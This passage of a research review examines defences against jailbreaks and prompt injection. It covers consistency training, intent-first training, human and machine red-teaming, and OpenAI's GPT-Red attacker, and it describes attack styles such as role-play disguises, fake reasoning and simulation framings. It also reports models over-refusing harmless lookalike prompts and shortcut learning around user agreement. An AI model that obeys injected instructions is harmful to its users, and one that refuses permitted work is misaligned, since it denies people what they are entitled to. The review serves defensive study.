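$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

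The other method trains the model so that its activations on the disguised prompt match its activations on the plain one, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench, and the disguises included role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those for direct preference optimisation, which rewards the refusal and penalises the model's earlier harmful answer, and for ordinary fine-tuning on replies from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

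| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | Jailbreaks that succeeded (WildGuardTest) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Attack-shaped harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference optimisation | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
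| Older model's replies | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training for consistent outputs stopped most jailbreaks, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. We would expect this because every training example paired a disguised prompt with a refusal, so refusing all disguised prompts fit the data perfectly.

The method doesn't require this imbalance. A disguised harmless request should get the same answer as the plain one, and training on such pairs would teach the model to ignore the disguise whether or not the request is harmful. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding it would fix the false refusals. WildJailbreak's results support this expectation. Jiang and colleagues also paired disguised requests with the refusals written for their plain versions, and they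 avoided false refusals by adding harmless lookalikes.

The damage also varied between models. Gemma 2 27B fell from 71.3% to 3.5% on ClearHarm with consistent outputs and still answered 90.5% of the attack-shaped harmless prompts, down from 93.3%. Part of the loss on Gemini came from how Irpan and colleagues picked the final model, since some other training settings were slightly less safe but led to much less refusal. The harmless test sets are also small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so differences of a few points mean little.

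### Grading the model's own replies

In the output version above, the model learns to copy a fixed set of replies. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that this leads a model to memorise surface features of the training prompts. They propose a version in which the model learns from its own attempts.

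At each step the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, writes its own reply to the disguised prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_T$, then reads the plain prompt and says how probable it would have found each token of that reply. The quantity to minimise, for the token $y_t$, is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

For example, the disguised prompt might ask for a novel scene about selling counterfeit goods, and the model might start to explain how to sell them. The frozen copy is given only a plain request for a tutorial on selling counterfeits, which it would refuse. It therefore gives the explanation a low probability, and training pushes the model away from giving it.

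Han and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench requests disguised with PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a role-play or scenario and revises it after each refusal. On new requests with ready-made PAIR disguises, the two methods did about equally well, with attacks succeeding 0% to 4% of the time. For a harder test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, against each finished defender. The attacker had 40 attempts per request. The table shows its success rate on 83 requests it hadn't trained on, and each defender's scores on MATH-500 (maths problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions, such as a required format).

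| Model and training | Attacker's success | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed replies | 16.9% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, own replies | 0.0% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed replies | 12.0% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, own replies | 1.2% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
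| gpt-oss-20b, fixed replies | 0.0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, own replies | 0.0% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper's abstract and main text give other averages for the fixed-reply method (about 13% and 5% attack success), but by those figures too, models that learned from their own replies were harder to attack than models that copied fixed ones. For gpt-oss-20b, attack success is zero with both methods, but the fixed-reply version can hardly do maths any more, so its safety is of little use.

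"Minimal" understates the losses in these runs, though. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 points on MATH-500 with the new method, about as much as with the old one, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on IFEval. The tables have no results for disguised harmless requests, where the earlier version did worst. The training data again pairs every disguise with a request the model should refuse, so the new method could have the same weakness.

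The near-zero attack rates are also weaker evidence about unfamiliar attackers than they seem. The training disguises were all PAIR role-plays and scenarios, some of them written by Qwen2.5-7B. The test attacker was the same model with PAIR examples in its instructions. A defender that had learned to recognise this family of attacks would get the same result.

The attacker may also have had trouble learning. If the defender flatly refuses every attempt in a group, all the rewards are zero and the GRPO update contains no signal. An attacker first trained against a weaker defender, or one using a different kind of attack, would be a better test.

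### Naming the intent before answering

The methods so far try to remove misleading cues. Another approach trains the model to work out what a request is for before it replies. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, take 100 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and the plain request behind each one. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, is given both versions and writes a short deduction of the hidden intent, followed by a safe reply. The model being trained is given only the disguised prompt, so it has to learn to produce the deduction itself.

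The training data also includes 500 harmless prompts with deductions in the same format. The deductions don't state whether a request is safe, because a wrong verdict there could lead to a wrong refusal. After training, a marker at the end of each prompt makes the model state the request's intent first.

The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4.1 gave an attack the highest possible harm score. DeepInception uses a template of nested fictional scenes, and the adaptive attack optimises a prompt over up to 200 attempts. "Plain refusals" means extra training on direct harmful requests and safe replies.

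| Model and training | PAIR | DeepInception | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 88% | 49% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain refusals | 98% | 37% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, intent first | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain refusals | 100% | 5% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, intent first | 22% | 6% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, none | 98% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain refusals | 96% | 69% | 48% |
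| GPT-4.1 mini, intent first | 40% | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains from training on 100 attacks, and the test attacks used different methods from the training attacks. But the gains are less complete than the percentages suggest, because only a score of 10 out of 10 counts as a successful attack. GPT-4.1 mini's replies to PAIR still averaged 6.5, so many of the "failed" attacks probably got some harmful help.

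It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from stating the intent, because the version trained on plain refusals lacked both the deductions and the jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues have some evidence that the deductions matter. When they gave the deductions from a trained model to the corresponding untrained model as extra context, jailbreaks succeeded much less often on Llama and almost never on GPT-4.1 mini, though the effect on Qwen was limited. But a Llama model trained only on the harmless prompts and their deductions stayed easy to attack, so learning to state an intent wasn't enough without examples of hidden harmful ones.

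The effect of this training on false refusals is only partly known. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused less on XSTest after training, and Yeo and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to "smash" an exam, a harmless request that sounds violent. But XSTest's questions are short and plain, so they don't show how the models treat harmless prompts that look like attacks. In the training data, all the harmful prompts were written like attacks, while the harmless ones were reasoning problems from a different source, so a prompt's form predicted its label as well as its intent did. Testing on harmless lookalikes would show whether the model had learned to refuse prompts because of their form. Intention Analysis, an earlier method that only instructs a model to state the intent, did badly on a test that included such lookalikes.

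### Rewrites with the wrong label

Every method that rewrites prompts assumes that the original label still applies afterward, but rewriting can make a harmful request harmless. For example, a request for a working phishing email may become a request for a story in which somebody receives one. If the training data still pairs the new request with a refusal, the model learns the kind of false refusal that the rewriting was meant to prevent.

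A few such mistakes can matter. If 5% of the 950 fictional attacks in the worked example had lost their harm in rewriting, about 48 harmless stories would be labeled "refuse" and 20 "answer". Adding the 950 fictional lookalikes reduces the wrong labels to less than 5% of the harmless fiction, so lookalikes limit this damage too.

Jiang and colleagues therefore use one automatic filter to discard rewrites that have drifted from the original request and another to discard those that are no longer risky. Both filters will make mistakes. If the second relies on obvious wording to detect risk, it will also discard the subtle attacks that a defender most needs to see.

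Consistency training makes the stronger assumption that the disguise never changes the right answer. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the disguised prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim, and the model trained on its own replies refuses. The refusal counts as a success because the plain request was for a phishing script. But a screenwriter could send the same prompt, and a good reply might write the scene without a usable script. A frozen model that is given only the plain request can't teach that reply. Irpan and colleagues mention the general risk that a model trained this way may learn to ignore too much.

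In prompt injection, even a harmless instruction counts as an attack if it appears where it doesn't belong. A useful lookalike is therefore text that mentions or quotes instructions without giving the assistant any. The lists of trigger words cover only a small part of such text.

### Links that nobody thought to break

Harmless lookalikes break the link between a cue and harm only if someone has included that cue in them. WildJailbreak contains harmless prompts for thousands of tactics because Jiang and colleagues looked for tactics. It has no particular protection against cues they didn't consider, such as prompt length or a difference between the instructions GPT-4 got for harmful and harmless requests.

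Besides jailbreaks, both consistency-training studies tried to stop models from agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and this part of their work left room for a small shortcut. They added a remark favouring one answer, such as "I think it's B", to multiple-choice questions and trained the model to answer as it would without the remark. The remark always favoured a wrong answer, so a model could do well in training, and on test questions built the same way, by avoiding whatever the user suggests. Han and colleagues report that this kind of agreement fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that the model learned to disagree with the user. The studies lacked harmless lookalikes, which here would be questions on which the user is right.

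One could look for such leftovers before training, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they trained a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. For attack-shaped prompts, this would mean deleting the request from each prompt and training a small classifier on the wrapping that remains. If the classifier can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the wrapping contains a clue to the label. Reliably cutting out the request is hard when a jailbreak spreads it over several sentences, and the method would find only clues that a small classifier can learn.

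## What do human-written attacks and several attackers add?

Harmless lookalikes break only the links that their makers thought of. Developers can also have more people and models write the attacks. Each writer's habits then appear in only some of the harmful prompts, so a defender that relies on those habits does worse in training. How much this helps depends on how much the writers differ and whether the harmless prompts change too.

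### What people contribute

People and models tend to miss different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that human testers often fail to find unnatural inputs that automated search finds, although the best attacker models do about as well as experienced testers. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's attacker model is weak at attacks that use images and at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation. Human attackers would have little trouble with the conversational ones.

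A large crowd of attackers doesn't guarantee variety, though. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email. To succeed, the text had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, and 8,648 attempts did.

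The researchers then looked for near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups. The largest contains 63 attacks in which the model is told it is inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant, so a defender trained on such a collection could learn one person's template as easily as an attacker model's. But the five groups contain only 117 attacks, while the benchmark built from the competition contains 2,679, so most of the collection doesn't follow these templates.

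People also write different attacks depending on which model they are attacking. The 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark's attacks were written against the weaker models, so a strong defender would learn little from many of them.

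Old public collections are weaker still. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on four sets of prompts that it labels as human red teaming, and at most 3.1% of the prompts in any set succeeded. The paper's own machine-written prompts succeeded about 80% of the time, but the researchers had kept only those that a classifier expected to break at least five of six smaller models. The older sets weren't filtered this way, so the comparison doesn't show that machines write better attacks. Diao and colleagues also note that public sets may end up in training data, in which case a low success rate could partly reflect memory.

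### Adding a few human attacks to many machine ones

The earlier fiction example suggests what human attacks could and couldn't fix. The attacker model put 95% of its attacks in a fictional frame, compared with 2% of the harmless prompts, and the defender could judge intent with 94% accuracy. Now suppose people write 100 of the 1,000 attacks and use fiction in 30% of theirs.

The training data then contains 885 fictional attacks and 115 non-fictional ones. Among non-fictional prompts that look harmful, about 108 are attacks and 59 are harmless, so the best decision is now to refuse them. Among fictional prompts that look innocent, about 53 are attacks and 19 are harmless, so refusing is still best. The defender learns to refuse all fiction and anything that looks harmful.

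The table compares this with the other training sets. For each set, it lists the rule that would make the fewest mistakes, the share of human attacks that rule catches, and the share of harmless requests it refuses on a service where 40% of harmless requests involve fiction.

| Training data | Best rule | Human attacks caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine attacks only | Refuse all fiction | 30% | 40% |
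| Harmless fiction added | Refuse fiction that looks harmful | 28% | 2% |
| 10% of attacks from people | Refuse all fiction and anything that looks harmful | 96% | 44% |
| Both changes | Refuse anything that looks harmful | 94% | 6% |

In this example, adding human attacks fixes only the missed attacks, and adding harmless lookalikes fixes only the false refusals. A small share of human attacks, about 20 in 1,000, would be enough to make an ideal defender start using its judgement of intent on non-fictional prompts.

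Real defenders probably need more than that, since training favours simple rules. In the language inference data that McCoy and colleagues studied, about one in nine relevant examples contradicted the shortcut, but the models used it anyway.

Developers already combine human-written and machine-written prompts. *JavelinGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on about 120,000 prompts, 63% of them safe. Scripts and a language model generated extra attacks, and human annotators wrote borderline prompts of the kind that guard models often flag by mistake. People may be good at writing these harmless lookalikes. But if models write most of the attacks and people write most of the harmless prompts, a prompt's origin again predicts its label.

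MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI sometimes starts with an attack that people devised and asks its attacker model for all the variations. This produces many examples of one human idea with little effort. The attacker model still writes the variations, so the defender trains on a new strategy in the same writing style.

The number of attacks matters as well as their source. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that block jailbreaks, used a language model to write long, multi-turn attacks. Training the filters on every successful attack made them flag too many harmless prompts, so the developers kept only some of the attacks and added a nearly equal number of machine-written harmless questions about the same kinds of dangerous topics. The remaining attacks and the harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data. A small batch of attacks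 can evidently greatly improve or worsen a filter.

There seem to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that keep the number of attacks fixed and vary only the human share. Without them, it is hard to separate the effect of human writing from that of extra examples, topics and strategies. A clean experiment would have people and an attacker model write attacks for the same list of requests, train copies of a defender on different mixtures of the two, and test every copy on attacks from a third writer.

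### Machine-trained defenders against people who adapt

There is some evidence on the related question of whether training against a machine helps against people. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to put its developer's instructions above those of less trusted sources. For example, a system message may tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker then writes a user message to extract it. The attacker was a frozen model without safety training that could test drafts on the current defender and revise them. Short programs judged the replies, which avoids most of the errors a language model would make as judge.

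Afterwards, 127 paid workers attacked the model before and after training, on the same types of task. They could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and the people who broke a given model on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Defender | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
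| After training, with a second check on replies | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is some of the best evidence that resistance to a machine attacker carries over to people. The workers wrote in their own styles, adapted to the model and tried harder against the trained version, but they broke only a third as many tasks. A defender that had learned only the machine attacker's prose would not have improved like this. The improvement may still be partly specific to the machine attacker, because the training score reached its ceiling on the simpler types of task while people could still break about one task in nine. But people had about 50 attempts at each task, so they may have been stronger attackers.

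A new machine attacker also made progress when Guo and colleagues trained it against the finished defender, whose weights were frozen. Its success rate started low and climbed throughout training, though more slowly with the second check on replies.

The same study tested false refusals directly. One family of training tasks consisted of harmless lookalikes, which were permitted requests that the attacker had rewritten to look forbidden. In one of these, the system message gives a password and adds that it isn't confidential. When this family was left out of training, the average score for avoiding false refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and the score for helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

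Also removing the simplest family of attack tasks brought these scores most of the way back, to 89.9% and 75.1%. This is likely because a model can pass many of the simple tasks by refusing, since a refusal never reveals a PIN. Most of the remaining tasks also require a particular output, such as a valid data file, so a refusal fails them. Some false refusals may therefore come from tasks that reward refusing, regardless of who writes the attacks. On harmless prompts from an outside collection, TensorTrust, the fully trained model did about as well as the original (90% compared with 91%).

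### One attacker and many defenders

OpenAI built on this work with GPT-Red, the attacker model that Wallace and colleagues describe. Its training started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's main models. In a repeat of the 2025 competition against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had divided their effort among 13 models without knowing which was which. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

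In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, which agrees with the loss of variety that Tava measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues had suggested training the attacker against several defenders, and OpenAI did so. In one run, the attacker faced nine frozen models. The researchers then replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to individual models.

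A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose three defenders each have a different weakness. A trick aimed at one weakness works 60% of the time on that defender and 10% of the time on the other two, while a general trick works 40% of the time on all three. An attacker that can't tell which defender it faces would average about 27% with any special trick, so it should settle on the general one. An attacker that can test drafts first can find the right special trick and reach 60%. Different defenders therefore encourage variety only if the attacker can tell them apart. GPT-Red could query its defenders, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of querying from the effect of having several defenders.

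In this example, the probing attacker varies its tricks across defenders but still uses only one against each. A single model in training would therefore see only the attacks that suit its own weaknesses, at least until it had learned to resist them. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red also writes varied attacks for the same situation, but they base this on reading examples and did not measure it. They also give no figures for how narrow the single-defender attackers were.

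They also compared three ways to attack a smaller defender during its training:

- a frozen model that simply wrote attacks
- a frozen model that could test drafts on the defender and revise them
- an attacker that trained alongside the defender.

The defender trained against the third became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. In a separate trial, attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it, but they became worse against other defenders and more likely to repeat themselves.

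These results favour co-training, but the first comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Unlike the other two attackers, the third was trained to attack, and it learned at the same time as the defender. A fourth condition, with an attacker that was trained and then frozen, would separate the effects of these two differences. The tests may also be biased towards co-training. The score was an average over direct prompt injection benchmarks, and five of the six listed in the paper consist of attacks by OpenAI's own attacker models. The paper acknowledges that model-written attacks are closer to those in training.

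The missing condition matters because it resembles what OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), many defenders helped to train the attacker, which finished training and then generated attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 mostly faced that one finished attacker.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists other attacks

OpenAI kept several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training. The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one data set from each area of use, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with files and tools. Once the model was finished, they had GPT-Red attack it in the scenarios of the 2025 competition and replayed attacks that people had written for that competition.

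| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of attacks, withheld data sets, coding | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% in every case, and up to 89% |
| Repeat of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, with access to the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Replayed attacks from the 2025 competition | People | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
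| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An attacker trained to specialise in them | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |

These are large improvements. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. Some of the tests contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled cases, so no model could reach 100% on them. The rate in the repeated competition also doesn't reflect the extra safeguards that protect the model in real use.

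The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% in the repeated competition and notes that small rates can still add up. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios may be much harder to break than others.

GPT-Red wrote the attacks for the tests in the first two rows, which makes those tests weak evidence about shortcuts. Splitting attacks by strength doesn't separate them by style, and attacks on a new data set still have the same writer. A defender that recognised GPT-Red's way of writing could do well on all of these tests. GPT-5.6 still failed on some, which suggests that either it doesn't rely on style alone or the strongest attacks look least like the rest.

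The replayed human attacks do have different writers, but they are an easy test because people wrote them for older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. Attacks from the competition didn't always work a second time, even on the model they had originally broken. The strategies may also have been familiar, which would make the human set a weaker test of unfamiliar attacks. Text that imitates the model's reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the competition, and an early version of GPT-Red had found the same trick, apparently without copying it. A better test of GPT-5.6 would let people respond to the defender, as in Guo and colleagues' study.

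Resistance also doesn't show which cues the model uses. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.6's reasoning includes "We have weird injected tool output instructions, ignore." "Weird" could mean that the instructions were out of place, which is the right thing to notice in a prompt injection, but it could equally refer to their wording. One could test this by putting harmless text in GPT-Red's style in the same places, such as a manual that tells its reader to run a command, and checking whether the model still uses it.

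It's also hard to credit the whole improvement to GPT-Red, because OpenAI published no version of GPT-5.6 trained without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for several generations on known prompt injections. On attacks through connected services such as email, resistance rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. The paper says that OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors as early as GPT-5.2, but the announcement says that this began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, the largest gain on this test came before OpenAI used those attacks. On a harder set for search and function calls, scores rose more steadily, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version.

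By contrast, the same document reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resists multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 does. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, so robustness seems to have grown mainly where the attacker was strong. The defender may have learned something specific to prompt injection, or there may have been little left to gain from training against a weak attacker.

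There is little published evidence on false refusals. Wallace and colleagues say they measured them, but the paper reports no figures, and the announcement says only that targeted tests showed no loss in normal abilities. The training should at least discourage blanket refusal, because the defender earned its reward for resisting an injection and finishing the user's task. User complaints couldn't show whether the training caused false refusals, because OpenAI also strengthened the separate safeguards around the model, which it says create friction for benign users.

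### Several attackers

GPT-Red shows how training against many defenders affects a single attacker, but it doesn't cover the reverse case. No published study appears to have compared a defender trained against several learning attackers with one trained against a single attacker. Wallace and colleagues argue that training many specialised attackers is unnecessary if one attacker's attacks are varied enough.

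Several attackers would help most if their habits differed. Suppose each attacker model's styles cover 30% of the attacks that people write. If their styles overlap at random, three attackers cover about 66% of human attacks. If all three come from the same base model and share the same habits, they still cover 30%. The evidence on machine prose suggests something in between. Ren and colleagues found that cues from one model's prose carried over poorly to another's, but Proebsting and Poliak found that models and people share some habits. In Tramèr and colleagues' work on images, adding a third source of attacks helped only slightly.

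A single attacker trained for variety, for example with a GFlowNet, can cover many strategies but still writes all of them in one model's prose. Several attackers built from different base models would vary the prose, but each might settle on a few strategies if rewarded only for success. A developer could combine the two approaches to vary both strategy and prose, though this would take more computation.

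More attackers could also make false refusals worse. If harmless training prompts never use the attackers' styles, the defender can learn to refuse every prompt in those styles without making a mistake in training. Each new attacker then adds another style in which the defender refuses harmless requests. Each attacker should therefore also rewrite harmless requests, as the attacker does in Liu and colleagues' co-training.

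OpenAI has used several attackers for testing, though not in a controlled comparison for training. Its benchmarks for direct prompt injection include attacks from separate runs that specialised in fake reasoning, in fake system messages and in oddly formatted text, and from a run against ten defenders. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all of them. The attackers all come from one company and probably write similar prose.

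With attackers from several companies, a developer could apply Fomin's test for detectors to a defender, leaving each attacker out of training in turn.
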